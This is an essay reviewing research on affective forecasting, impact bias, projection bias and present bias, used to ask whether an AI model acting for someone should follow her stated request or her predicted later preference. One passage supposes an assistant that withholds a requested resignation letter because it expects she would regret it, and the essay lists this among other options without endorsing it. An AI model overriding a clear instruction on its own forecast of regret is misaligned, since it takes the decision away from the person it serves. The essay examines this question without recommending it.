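# Affective Forecasting, Projection Bias, and Whether an AI Should Serve Present or Later Preferences

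## Present requests, later reactions and what an AI is asked to serve

Affective forecasting is predicting how one will feel after an event, such as a house move or a divorce. Many everyday requests rest on such predictions, and psychologists and economists have found that people get them wrong in fairly regular ways. These errors matter to anyone who acts on another person's instructions, as AI assistants increasingly do. An assistant may send a letter or spend money days after the person asked. It is then unclear whether the assistant should serve what the person wants when she asks or what she will want when the results arrive.

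After a bad week at work, a woman tells her AI assistant on Friday night to send her resignation on Monday morning. Three months later, she may be glad or sorry.

She is the principal, the person on whose behalf the AI acts. Query time is Friday night, when she says what she wants, and her stated intention is that the letter be sent. Outcome time is when the results reach her, and her later preference is what she then wants or wishes had been done. Outcome time is harder to pin down than query time because the results of leaving a job arrive over a long period, from the manager's reply on Monday to the first month without a salary to a new job if she finds one. Three months is a convention, and her view after three years could be different again.

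Either reaction is plausible. *When is the grass greener on the other side* (2020), a study of job changes, uses a British survey that followed 10,000 people annually for 18 years. Only those who moved up the occupational ladder had a marked "honeymoon" after the change. Those who moved down were dissatisfied for several years. So her reaction depends a good deal on whether her next job is a step up or down, which she probably does not know on Friday night.

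The economist Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2020) reports an experiment on a question close to hers. He set up a website where people who could not make up their minds tossed a virtual coin, and he surveyed them two and six months later. The most popular major life decision was "Should I quit my job?", with 2,186 tosses. On major decisions, people whose coin came up for change were more likely to make the change, and were happier six months later, than people whose coin came up for staying put. That is some reason to think that people who waver over resigning are too inclined to stay. It bears less on a woman who has stopped wavering, and Levitt warns that his volunteers were far from representative.

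Being "glad" about a decision can mean feeling happy afterward or endorsing the choice, and his surveys suggest the two are only weakly related. At two months he asked people how happy they were, whether they had made the correct decision, and whether they would choose the same way again. Happiness correlated only 0.18 with thinking the decision correct and 0.10 with being willing to repeat it (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Even answers to the two questions about the decision correlated only 0.28 with each other. A woman who resigns can be miserable three months later and still stand by her choice, or be in good spirits and wish she had stayed. Her later preference is her view of the choice, and her mood is at most a clue to it.

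### Requests that contain a forecast

Her instruction probably rests on an unstated prediction that she will feel better once she is out. In *Miswanting*, the psychologists Gilbert and Wilson (2006) argue that wanting normally works this way. They describe liking as a matter of how a thing makes us feel, and wanting as "a prediction of liking". Someone who says she wants a doughnut is in effect claiming that she feels a bit low and that fried dough will make her feel better. The prediction can be wrong even when the doughnut is fine. They also describe a diner who orders a cheeseburger, gets one that looks and smells exactly as cheeseburgers do, and has no interest in eating it.

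Many requests to an assistant take the form "I want X because I expect to feel Y." The expected feeling is an affective forecast, which can be wrong even when the request is clear. The woman may overestimate how strong her relief will be or how long it will last, an error psychologists call impact bias. Or she may expect her tastes in the spring to be closer to her tastes on a bad Friday than they will be, which economists call projection bias. Her request may also rest on forecasts that aren't about feelings, such as that she will find another job by summer. An assistant can at least check that forecast against the vacancies in her field, but it has nothing comparable to check her expected feelings against.

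Gilbert and Wilson's account does not fit every request, because some requests do not depend on a prediction of how the person will feel. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to submit her resignation because her employer wants her to sign accounts she knows are false. She may expect to be poorer and unhappier for a year, but her instruction still stands. Similarly, a man who asks his assistant to transfer the money he promised his brother is keeping a promise, not predicting that he will enjoy the transfer.

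A rough test of whether a request depends on a forecast of feeling is whether the person would withdraw it on learning that the expected feeling would never come. The doughnut buyer would, but the man who owes his brother money would not. Many people would have to think about it because their reasons are mixed. The woman, for example, may be both tired of her manager and troubled by the accounts. A request that doesn't depend on a forecast can still conflict with a later preference. A year later, she may think her scruple about the accounts was foolish. She would then have changed her mind about the principle without having mispredicted her feelings.

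### Utility in choosing, in living and in memory

Economists use "utility" for what an option is worth to a person, but *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes several meanings of the word. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has when someone chooses, which economists infer from the choice. If a traveller pays ten pounds extra for a window seat, they infer that the seat is worth at least that much to her when she books. Experienced utility is the pleasure or discomfort she feels minute by minute during the flight, from the view and her cramped knees. Remembered utility is her evaluation afterwards, which may depend mostly on one clear sight of the Alps. Strictly, the paper treats remembered utility as a retrospective way of reporting experience and calls the minute-by-minute quantity instant utility. It also uses the term predicted utility for beliefs about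 how an outcome will feel, and an affective forecast is such a belief.

Their example of how choice and experience can differ is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him every time he takes out the toast. Each morning he has forgotten the shocks, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him, but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

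People with ordinary memories show a milder version of the problem. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in a Toronto hospital in which patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and later judged the procedure as a whole. The overall judgement correlated well with the average of the worst moment and the final moments (0.67) but had almost no correlation with the length of the procedure (0.03), although lengths varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes. In a follow-up with 682 patients, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less so than what had gone before. The patients in that half remembered the procedure more favourably, even though they had experienced more discomfort in total.

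This makes it harder to treat the woman's verdict at three months as the truth about her resignation, because by then she is judging from memory. The experiments do not establish that people remember a job the way they remember a colonoscopy, but if they do, a vile last fortnight could make her remember several tolerable years as worse than they were. Her later preference may therefore rest on a distorted memory, just as her stated intention on Friday may rest on a bad forecast.

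Kahneman and colleagues also acknowledge that the hedonic measure does not suit all human outcomes. They apply it only where someone has first made a separate value judgement that pleasure and pain are a relevant standard for the outcome. The case of the woman who will not sign false accounts is an obvious candidate for exclusion.

### Present bias

People can also reverse a choice without making any error about their feelings. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They expect that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours, but that most people asked again on April 1 would put the work off. They call the underlying tendency present-biased preferences, meaning that when someone weighs two future moments, the earlier one gains relative weight as it gets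 closer.

In the usual model, a person gives a weight of 1 to whatever happens now and β × δ^x to anything x periods away. δ represents ordinary impatience, which grows steadily with delay. β is an extra discount applied equally to everything later than now, and present bias means that β is below 1. If δ is 1 and β is 0.8, then in February, when both jobs lie in the future, she compares 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 with 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and picks the shorter one. On April 1 the seven hours count in full, so she compares 7 with 6.4 and postpones the work. With δ at 1, any β below 7/8 produces the same reversal. Ordinary impatience cannot produce it, because δ alone never changes the ranking of two fixed dates as they approach.

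O'Donoghue and Rabin also distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee that they will waver, from naive people, who do not. Only sophisticated people have a reason to restrict their own later choices, and the two economists cite Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that some people do.

The resignation could therefore have a second history. Perhaps the woman decided calmly in January that she ought to leave, and has avoided the awkward conversation every Monday since. Telling an assistant on Friday to send the letter is then a sensible way to commit herself, and her hesitation on Monday is the result of the bias. In the first history, a bad week led to the instruction, and her hesitation on Monday might reflect better judgment. An assistant that sees only the Friday message and the Monday hesitation cannot tell which history is true.

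Economists have the same difficulty with real data. In their later review, *Present Bias* (2015), O'Donoghue and Rabin complain that colleagues are sometimes too quick to attribute behaviour to present bias when it has other causes, such as projection bias. Their example is a shopper who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packets. She may be rationing herself because she knows she would overeat, or she may equally be underestimating, time after time, how hungry she will be at home.

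### What intent alignment leaves open

Researchers who want AI systems to serve people have mostly stated that aim without mentioning affective forecasting or projection bias. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He has since called this property intent alignment, for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

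Christiano's definition of alignment concerns what the AI is trying to do, not how much it knows or how well it performs. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, when she prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Learning more about her would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano treats working out what she wants, including when to ask her, as part of the AI's task.

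Intent alignment differs from aligning an AI with a person's values or her good. Those would have the AI pursue whatever she cares about or whatever is best for her, even if she has not asked. The Alignment Forum post *What term do people use for the definition of alignment* illustrates the difference with an employer who wants his parents to be well looked after but does not intend for his employee to look after them.

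Christiano's definition leaves open whether "wants" refers to present or later wants. On Monday morning, one assistant might send the letter because the woman asked it to, another might hold it back because it predicts that by spring she would regret sending it, and a third might ask her again before doing anything. Each could be trying in good faith to do what she wants. Christiano conceded in 2018 that "what H wants", where H is the human, was even harder to pin down than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

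The omission does little harm when the outcome comes soon after the request. If she asks for a spelling correction, she sees the result in seconds, and her judgment of spelling is unlikely to have changed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that most alignment methods assume the preferences they elicit don't change. They accept this as reasonable for systems that deal with people over fairly short periods. But they argue that the assumption fails for an assistant that helps one person over months or years, and that it becomes unclear what being aligned with that person means.

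Ambiguity can also come from conflict among a person's present preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) draw attention to meta-preferences, the preferences people have about their own preferences. On Friday night, the woman may want to resign and also want not to be someone who resigns in a temper. An AI that infers her intention from her words has to choose between these wants, even before it considers how she will feel in the spring.

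Her case raises two questions. How often, and why, do people's later preferences differ from their stated intentions? When they differ, which should guide an AI that acts on someone's behalf?

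## How well people predict their feelings

A person's later preference can differ from their stated intention because the intention rested on a bad affective forecast. In a 2003 review, Wilson and Gilbert, who also wrote *Miswanting*, divided such forecasts into predictions of valence (whether the feeling will be good or bad), the particular emotion, its intensity and its duration. The woman who resigns on a Friday night expects to feel good, and specifically to feel relief. She also has some idea, probably a vague one, of how strong the relief will be and how long it will last.

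People usually predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad. They are also reasonably good at predicting which emotion they will feel, although they tend to expect one emotion when the event brings several. The woman may feel relieved, but also guilty about the colleagues who inherit her work. Most of the known errors are in predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last.

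Impact bias is an error in predicting how much an event will change one's feelings. Suppose the woman would rate her happiness at 5 on a scale from 1 to 9 if she stayed in her job. She expects to be at 8 three months after leaving, but she is at 6. She predicted a change of 3 points and the change was 1, so she overestimated the impact by 2. A colleague who expects dismissal to take him from 5 to 2, but ends up at 4, has also overestimated the impact by 2, even though he underestimated his happiness.

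Let F be the forecast, E the experienced feeling and B the feeling the person would have had without the event. Impact bias occurs when F and E lie on the same side of B and |F − B| is larger than |E − B|. Researchers can rarely observe B, so in practice they compare F with E. They call it overestimation when people forecast more happiness than they feel after a good event, or less than they feel after a bad one.

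People can misjudge how intense a feeling will be, how long it will last, or both. The woman could be right about how relieved she will feel on Monday but wrong about June. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, note that most studies do not separate the two errors. Researchers typically take a single rating after the event, so a forecast that is too extreme at that point could come from a mistake about the feeling's peak or about how fast it fades.

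The literature also tends to focus on inaccurate forecasts. According to Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, 66 percent of the articles in two meta-analyses did so, with words such as "error", "bias" and "failure" in their titles. Yet some studies find that people forecast accurately, and others that they underestimate what they will feel.

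### Focalism

One of the two main causes psychologists have proposed for impact bias is focalism, the habit of thinking about the event and little else. Suppose a football fan tries to guess on Tuesday how he will feel in the days after Saturday's game. He pictures the final whistle and his friends' faces, but not the lecture, lunch queue and unstarted essay waiting on Monday. When Monday comes, those things take up most of his attention, and the result affects his mood only when he thinks of it. His forecast may have been right for those moments but far too strong for the day as a whole.

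Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this idea on American college football fans in 2000. The fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. Before making their forecasts, some fans filled in a diary estimating how much time they would spend on classes, meals, friends and other activities in the days after the game. The exercise made their forecasts less extreme but did not remove the error.

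Levine and colleagues later calculated the size of the error in these and many other studies as Hedges's g, the gap between forecast and experience divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the football studies, they got 0.71 and 1.10.

Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert found a related narrowing of attention in 2003, at a university that assigns students to dormitories by lottery. Students expected their assigned house to affect their happiness much more than it did, with an effect size of about 1.0 in both of the paper's studies. When asked what makes people happy in a house, they sensibly ranked social life above physical features. But social life differed little between houses, while location and rooms differed a lot. When students compared houses, they focused on these differences and neglected social life, which they considered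 more important.

### Immune neglect

The other proposed cause is immune neglect, people's failure to foresee how they will cope. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues introduced the idea in 1998, using "psychological immune system" as a name for the ways people make bad news bearable. A man whose job application fails starts to notice that the commute would have been long and that he never liked the manager. He thinks he is seeing the job more clearly, not consoling himself. Because he doesn't notice the process, he has no memory of it to draw on when he next predicts how a rejection will feel, and he expects the pain to last longer than it will.

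One of their six studies tested this directly. Volunteers interviewed for a job, with either a single interviewer or a panel making the decision. One person's opinion is easier to dismiss than a panel's, but the volunteers predicted equally lasting disappointment in both cases. Ten minutes after the rejection, those rejected by a single interviewer felt better than those rejected by a panel. Focalism alone would not explain that difference, since both groups had the same event to think about.

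The tenure study in the same paper is better known. The researchers asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being granted or denied tenure (a permanent post). They also asked former assistant professors who had already had their decision how happy they were. The forecasters expected the decision to make a large and lasting difference, but those who had been denied tenure reported being about as happy as those who had received it. Levine and colleagues put the overestimation at 0.69, and their figures for the paper's six studies range from −0.10 (no overestimation) to 1.06.

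The tenure study compared one group's forecasts with another group's reported happiness, so it cannot show whether any individual professor was wrong. Professors who had done well after being refused tenure may also have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. People can overestimate an event's impact and still be affected by it, as were those in the British survey who moved down the occupational ladder.

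### The objection about measurement

In the standard procedure, a researcher asks people to imagine an event and rate how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. When that time comes, the researcher asks how happy they are "in general" without mentioning the event. Although the wording matches, Levine and colleagues argue that people answer two different questions. For example, someone who has just imagined his candidate losing an election takes "how happy will you feel?" to mean "how happy will you feel about that?" Weeks later, with no mention of the election, he reports how happy he is with his life as a whole.

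This objection differs from focalism, in which a person understands that the question concerns his general mood but wrongly expects the event to dominate it. According to the objection, he has instead predicted his feelings about the event, and may have been right. Those feelings can differ widely from general mood. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after September 11, 2001. The entries from the two periods did not differ, yet when the same people reported how they felt about the attacks, they described intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

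They tested the objection by surveying students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, three weeks before the 2008 presidential election and again one to three days after it. The analysis covered the 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. A random half forecast how happy they would feel "in general" if Obama won, and the others forecast how happy they would feel about his victory. The wording made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters forecast 7.43 on the general question and 7.50 on the specific one, and McCain's supporters forecast 3.01 and 3.06.

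The wording of the second survey made a large difference. Among students who rated their happiness in general, both groups of supporters had overestimated the election's effect, Obama's moderately (g = 0.48) and McCain's much more (g = 1.44). Among students who rated their happiness about the result, McCain's supporters had forecast accurately, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had forecast. Forecasts correlated 0.89 with feelings about the result but only 0.30 with feelings in general. The 0.89 slightly overstates how well individuals forecast, because it pools two groups whose reactions were predictably different.

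In another study, 200 students answered one of the two forecasting questions and then explained how they had understood it. Between 75 and 81 percent of those who got the general question, depending on how the options were phrased, thought it was about the election.

Focalism might itself cause that misreading, so Levine and colleagues tried to prevent the misreading without prompting people to think about other parts of their lives. Two weeks before a midterm exam, psychology students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after they got their grade. Half of them first answered two extra questions, about how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. This made the general question hard to mistake for one about the grade. Most students (77 percent) did worse than they had expected. Those who had not seen the extra questions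 had forecast 4.42 for this outcome and reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those who had seen them forecast 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63. Forecasts of feelings about the grade itself were close, at 4.34 against a reported 4.04.

About two thirds of the error disappeared, but the extra questions may have given students a hint as well as clarifying what was being asked. Asking a student whether a grade will affect her mood suggests that it might not, which could make her forecast more moderate even if she had already understood the original question.

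The same paper includes a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 9,870 participants. The overestimation was moderate overall (g = 0.55), but its size depended heavily on what the researchers asked after the event and when they asked it.

| Feelings people reported | Time of the report | Hedges's g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general | After a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| In general | Immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
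| About the event | After a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| About the event | Immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

People's predictions reliably overestimated their feelings only when researchers asked a general question after a delay, which is the usual procedure. Right after an event people are still thinking about it, which would explain why the wording matters less then.

In a 2013 reply, *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, Wilson and Gilbert defended the view that people overestimate the intensity of their reactions and criticised the methods of the meta-analysis. Levine and her colleagues argued in their rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, that people show the bias when they predict how they will feel in general, but not when they predict how strongly they will feel about an event.

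The meta-analysis is weakest on the comparison that matters most here, feelings about an event some time after it. Only seven entries cover this. Five of them show overestimation of between 0.58 and 0.80, which is not small, and the other two are negative. Their average does not differ significantly from zero because the entries are few and inconsistent. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers had asked a specific question after a delay. The case for accuracy therefore rests more on the election and exam studies, in which they held the event constant and varied only the question. Those studies show that the usual procedure exaggerates the bias, but not that people are accurate about every event months later.

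### Absolute and relative accuracy

Researchers can also disagree about how good the same forecasts are because accuracy can mean two things. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling distinguished absolute accuracy, which is how close the forecast is to the feeling, from relative accuracy, which is whether higher forecasts go with higher feelings.

Suppose three people forecast their happiness in a new flat on a scale from 0 to 100. Ana forecasts 80, Ben 60 and Cara 40. A month after moving, they report 60, 50 and 40. Their forecasts were 10 points too high on average, so their absolute accuracy is poor, but the forecasts ranked them correctly, and the correlation between forecast and feeling is 1. Now suppose three others forecast 60, 50 and 40 and report 40, 60 and 50. Their average forecast is exactly right, but their forecasts are useless for telling who will be happiest, and the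 correlation is −0.5.

Mathieu and Gosling concluded that people's forecasts usually miss the actual level of feeling but do better at showing who will feel more and who less. Even this relative accuracy was modest. The average correlation between forecasts and actual feelings across 16 studies was 0.28, which means that forecasts accounted for about 8 percent of the differences in what people went on to feel.

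Relative and absolute accuracy matter for different choices. Someone choosing between two flats at the same rent needs to know only which one she will like more, so overestimating both by 10 points does no harm. Someone deciding whether a flat is worth an extra £200 a month needs to know how much more she will like it, so an absolute error can cost her money. The 0.28 is also a correlation across different people, whereas a person making a choice has to rank her own options, which may be easier or harder.

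### Intensity, frequency and mood

After their exchange with Wilson and Gilbert, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, distinguished how intensely people feel about an event, how often they have feelings about it, and how much it changes their overall mood. They collected forecasts and later reports from 643 college students waiting for a midterm grade and from 706 US citizens around the 2016 presidential election. People forecast intensity fairly well but were less accurate about frequency and mood, and they overestimated the effect on mood more as time passed after the event.

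Lench and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because intensity, frequency and mood depend on different things. Intensity depends largely on how important the event is to the person, and people's views of what is important to them change slowly. Frequency depends on how often the person thinks about the event, which depends on what else is going on. Mood depends on coping, which continues for weeks. Their three experiments support part of this explanation. Changes in how important an event seemed caused errors in predicting intensity, and changes in how often people thought about it caused errors in predicting frequency. On this account, focalism mainly distorts forecasts of frequency, and immune neglect mainly those of mood.

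People may also predict the intensity of their feelings accurately over long periods. Doré and colleagues (2016) compared people's forecasts of their feelings about the September 11 attacks with what they felt several years later. Lench and colleagues cite the result as evidence that people predict the intensity of their reaction to a specific event far better than they predict their general mood.

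Elections suit this research because voters know the date and one side is sure to lose. *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* (Dolan, 2024), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes a study in which most people overestimated how intensely they would feel, but Donald Trump's supporters with especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden underestimated it. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) asked people to forecast their emotional reactions and also changes in their enduring psychological traits. Trait changes are harder to predict and perhaps more important to someone deciding on behalf of her later self.

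People also underestimate some pleasures. Yang, Conner and Sheeran (2025), in *Foreseeing versus feeling*, followed 857 people for three months and found that they generally underestimated how good eight health behaviours would make them feel. Other researchers have found the same about conversations with strangers. Someone who asks to cancel a gym membership may therefore be making the opposite mistake from the woman who predicted how she would feel about resigning.

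*Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and Lench, 2023) examined whether people base decisions on how intense they expect their feelings to be. It followed 178 graduating medical students in California who had ranked hospital training programmes and were about to be matched by a central service, using rankings from both sides. The students said they had relied mostly on the expected intensity of their feelings, rather than the frequency or duration. They also forecast their happiness for an evening in the week after the match, and predicted its intensity more accurately than its frequency or duration. In three further studies, people also relied mostly on intensity when they applied to universities, voted for a president or considered travelling during the Covid-19 pandemic.

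Carlson and colleagues take this as evidence that affective forecasts are more useful than their reputation suggests. They also note that life satisfaction correlates more closely with how often people feel happy than with how intensely, which supports a less cheerful reading. A training programme lasts between three and seven years, and a doctor spends most of that time thinking about patients, sleep and the rota. She can correctly predict how thrilled she will be whenever she remembers that she got her first choice, and still not have predicted how she will feel for most of those years. On this reading, the misunderstanding that Levine and colleagues found in the laboratory also occurs in ordinary decisions. People ask themselves how they will feel about the outcome, answer accurately, and treat the answer as a prediction about their lives.

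### Ordinary days

Most requests to an assistant concern dinners and meetings rather than elections or careers, and until recently there was little evidence about how well people forecast their feelings in everyday life. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 adults in Australia for a week. A phone app prompted them nine times a day to rate four positive and four negative feelings, such as "relaxed" and "anxious", from 0 to 100. Each evening they rated their feelings over the whole day and forecast those for the next. They also forecast their feelings for the week at the start of the study and looked back on them at the end.

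The table gives the average error in points, with a plus sign where people forecast more of a feeling than they reported.

| Forecast | Compared with ratings in the moment | Compared with ratings looking back |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings, next day | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Negative feelings, next day | +5.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Positive feelings, next week | +3.3 | −2.2 (not significant) |
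| Negative feelings, next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

The next-day errors are small. Moeck and colleagues describe the weekly errors as slight too, which is fair for positive feelings but not for negative ones. People forecast an average of 39.7 for negative feelings over the week and reported 23.7 in the moment, so they expected about two thirds more bad feeling than they had. Relative to the spread of individual errors, the difference is 0.89. This figure is calculated differently from Hedges's g, but it is about as large as the 0.80 that Levine and colleagues found for the standard procedure.

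The size of the error also depends on whether forecasts are compared with feelings recorded at the time or with later memories. People remembered more negative feeling than they had recorded, so their forecasts were closer to their memories than to their experience. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts resemble memories because people draw on memory for both. The difference between recorded and remembered feeling parallels the distinction between experienced and remembered utility. A person who dreads a week and later remembers it as fairly bad will think she predicted it quite well, although most of its hours were better than she had expected.

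Relative accuracy was modest. When people forecast a day 10 points more positive than they usually forecast, it turned out about 3 points more positive than their usual day. The results for negative feelings were similar. The forecasts still predicted the next day's feelings after Moeck and colleagues controlled for how people felt on the day they made them, so people were not merely extending their current mood. Weekly forecasts were less consistently accurate. People who forecast more positive or negative feeling than others also recorded more of it in the moment, but their forecasts did not predict how they rated the week afterwards. This may be partly because a programming error meant that only 157 people gave that final rating.

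In a second study, each morning for two weeks, 69 Stanford University students and alumni named the thing they were least looking forward to that day. They forecast how it would make them feel on a scale from 1 to 5, and in the evening they reported how it had made them feel. Moeck and colleagues expected overestimation because of a theory by Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge that people are most likely to overestimate their reactions to events that seem large, likely and close. Participants overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 of a point and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15, each about 4 percent of the scale. The overestimation was twice as large for boredom and anxiety, and there was no significant error for sadness and disgust.

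Participants could also be wrong about the event itself. In 176 of the evening surveys, they reported that the situation had not gone at all as expected, and Moeck and colleagues excluded 28 cases in which it had clearly never happened. Excluding them is correct in a study of how well people forecast their reactions to events. But someone who cancels a meeting because she dreads it is also predicting how it will go, and she could be wrong about the meeting or about how it would make her feel.

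### How large the error is

On average, people can predict how they will feel over a day, or about a minor event later the same day, to within a few percent of the scale. They tend to slightly overestimate both good and bad feelings, but for events they dread, they overestimate the bad feelings and underestimate the good ones. Errors this small would rarely justify an assistant doubting a request. Over a week, forecasts of good feelings remain close, but forecasts of bad feelings can be off by 8 to 16 points on a 100-point scale.

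Estimates over months and years are larger and less certain. The tenure and housing studies found overestimation of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, but both used the general question, which exaggerates it. If clarifying the question removed two thirds of the error everywhere, as it did for students with disappointing grades, an effect of 0.80 would shrink to about 0.27. That share comes from a single sample and an event that students get over quickly, so it is only a rough guide. There does seem to be good evidence that the longer the delay, the more people overestimate an event's effect on their mood.

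The woman who resigns on Friday is therefore probably right that she will feel relieved whenever she thinks about having left, and may even be right about how relieved. But she is likely to overestimate how often she will think about it by the spring and how much happier she will be on an ordinary day. That error could change her decision if she is giving up a good salary because she expects to be happier, but it may not if she is resigning to escape a manager she cannot bear.

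## Projecting the present state onto the future: projection bias and hot-cold empathy gaps

The woman who resigns on a Friday night is tired and angry when she gives the instruction, and by spring she will probably be neither. Even without impact bias, her forecast may be wrong because she makes it in that state. This error is called projection bias.

People with projection bias expect to change, but they underestimate how much. Most of us know, for example, that we will calm down by Monday or be hungry again by six.

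### A formula for the error

*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) expresses this as a formula. Let u(c, s) be the satisfaction a person gets at a given moment from consuming c while in state s. Consumption is defined broadly and includes owning a mug or spending a day at work. Her state is anything that alters her tastes, such as hunger, mood or habit. If she is now in state s′, her prediction of how much she will enjoy c later, in state s, is ũ(c, s | s′), where the tilde marks a prediction and the bar means "made while in".

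ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is what she will feel, and u(c, s′) is what she would feel about the same thing in her present state. Her prediction is a weighted average of the two, and α, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on her present state. She predicts correctly when α = 0 and expects her tastes not to change when α = 1. In between, she predicts the direction of the change correctly but underestimates its size.

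Suppose a month in the woman's job is worth 5 to her when she is her usual self and −10 when she feels as she does on Friday, and a month without the job is worth 0. If α is 0.4, she predicts on Friday that a month at work in the spring will be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1. She has allowed for calming down, but not enough, and she resigns from a job she would have preferred to keep. Projection bias is a reason to doubt her forecast only if the week was unusual. If every week is like this one, s and s′ are the same state and she makes no error, however large α is.

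Loewenstein and colleagues call this version "simple projection bias" and acknowledge that it is too simple to serve as a general definition. It uses a single α for every kind of state, so a person must be as bad at imagining thirst as at imagining a cocaine addiction. Hungry people must also be as bad at imagining fullness as full people are at imagining hunger. The model assumes that people know what state they will be in and misjudge only how it will affect their tastes. They also mention noise as a possible exception to the rule that people correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but it tends to irritate them more and more.

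The 2002 draft of the same paper suggests that predictions fall between present and future tastes because people start from how they feel now, adjust for what will be different, and stop adjusting too soon. Other errors follow a similar pattern. For example, people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it.

### Hunger a week ahead

Hunger provides some of the clearest evidence, because everyone has been hungry thousands of times and ought to be able to predict its effects. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The options were apples, bananas, crisps, borrelnoten (nuts in a crunchy coating), Mars bars and Snickers bars. Each person chose a week ahead, knowing whether the snack would arrive just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Some people chose when full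 and others when hungry, which gave four groups of 50. A week later the researchers came back at the promised time, pretended to have no record of the earlier choice, and let everyone choose again.

The table gives the percentage of each group that chose an unhealthy snack. The percentages for choices on the day are calculated from the numbers of people who changed their minds.

| State when choosing ahead | State when the snack arrived | Unhealthy, chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy, chosen on the day |
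|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People who had just eaten lunch knew that hunger would change their tastes. When they chose a snack for the following week, 26 percent picked something unhealthy if it would arrive after lunch, and 56 percent did if it would arrive in the late afternoon. But choices also depended on how hungry people were when asked, even though that has nothing to do with what they would want after lunch a week later. Among people whose snack would arrive after lunch, 42 percent of those who were hungry when asked chose an unhealthy one, compared with 26 percent of those who were full.

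We can roughly estimate α from these numbers. Suppose that the choices of people who were hungry both times reflect true tastes when hungry (78 percent), and the choices of people who were full both times reflect true tastes when full (26 percent). For those who were hungry now but would be full later, the formula becomes 42 = (1 − α) × 26 + α × 78, so α = 16/52, or about 0.31. For those who were full now but would be hungry later, 56 = (1 − α) × 78 + α × 26, so α = 22/52, or about 0.42.

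Neither figure is a real measurement, because the formula concerns how much one person enjoys a thing and the table counts people. The 42 percent could arise because everybody's predictions are about a third of the way towards their present tastes, or because 31 percent of people choose as if their present hunger would last and the rest predict perfectly (0.69 × 26 + 0.31 × 78 ≈ 42). The distinction matters to an assistant because in the second case most people's requests need no correction. With 50 people in a group, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between 0.31 and 0.42 could easily be due to chance. Read and van Leeuwen concluded that the error was about equally large in both directions.

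Some sources give different figures for this experiment. One table in the original paper implies 44 and 54 percent for the mixed groups, which would give an α of 0.35 and 0.46. The 2000 and 2002 drafts of *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* swap the 42 and the 56, which would raise α to 0.58 and 0.69. The published article prints them correctly.

The 2000 draft also describes a 1998 supermarket experiment in which Gilbert, Gill and Wilson asked some shoppers to eat a muffin before shopping. Items that weren't on the shopping list made up 34 percent of what they bought, compared with 51 percent for those who hadn't eaten one. Some of the extra purchases may have been items the hungry shoppers were happy to have later, so this is weaker evidence of a mistake than the snack study.

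### What a mug is worth to its owner

People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. The usual explanation is that losing a thing hurts more than gaining it pleases. Ownership therefore changes tastes, and projection bias should lead people who do not own a thing to underestimate how attached to it they would become.

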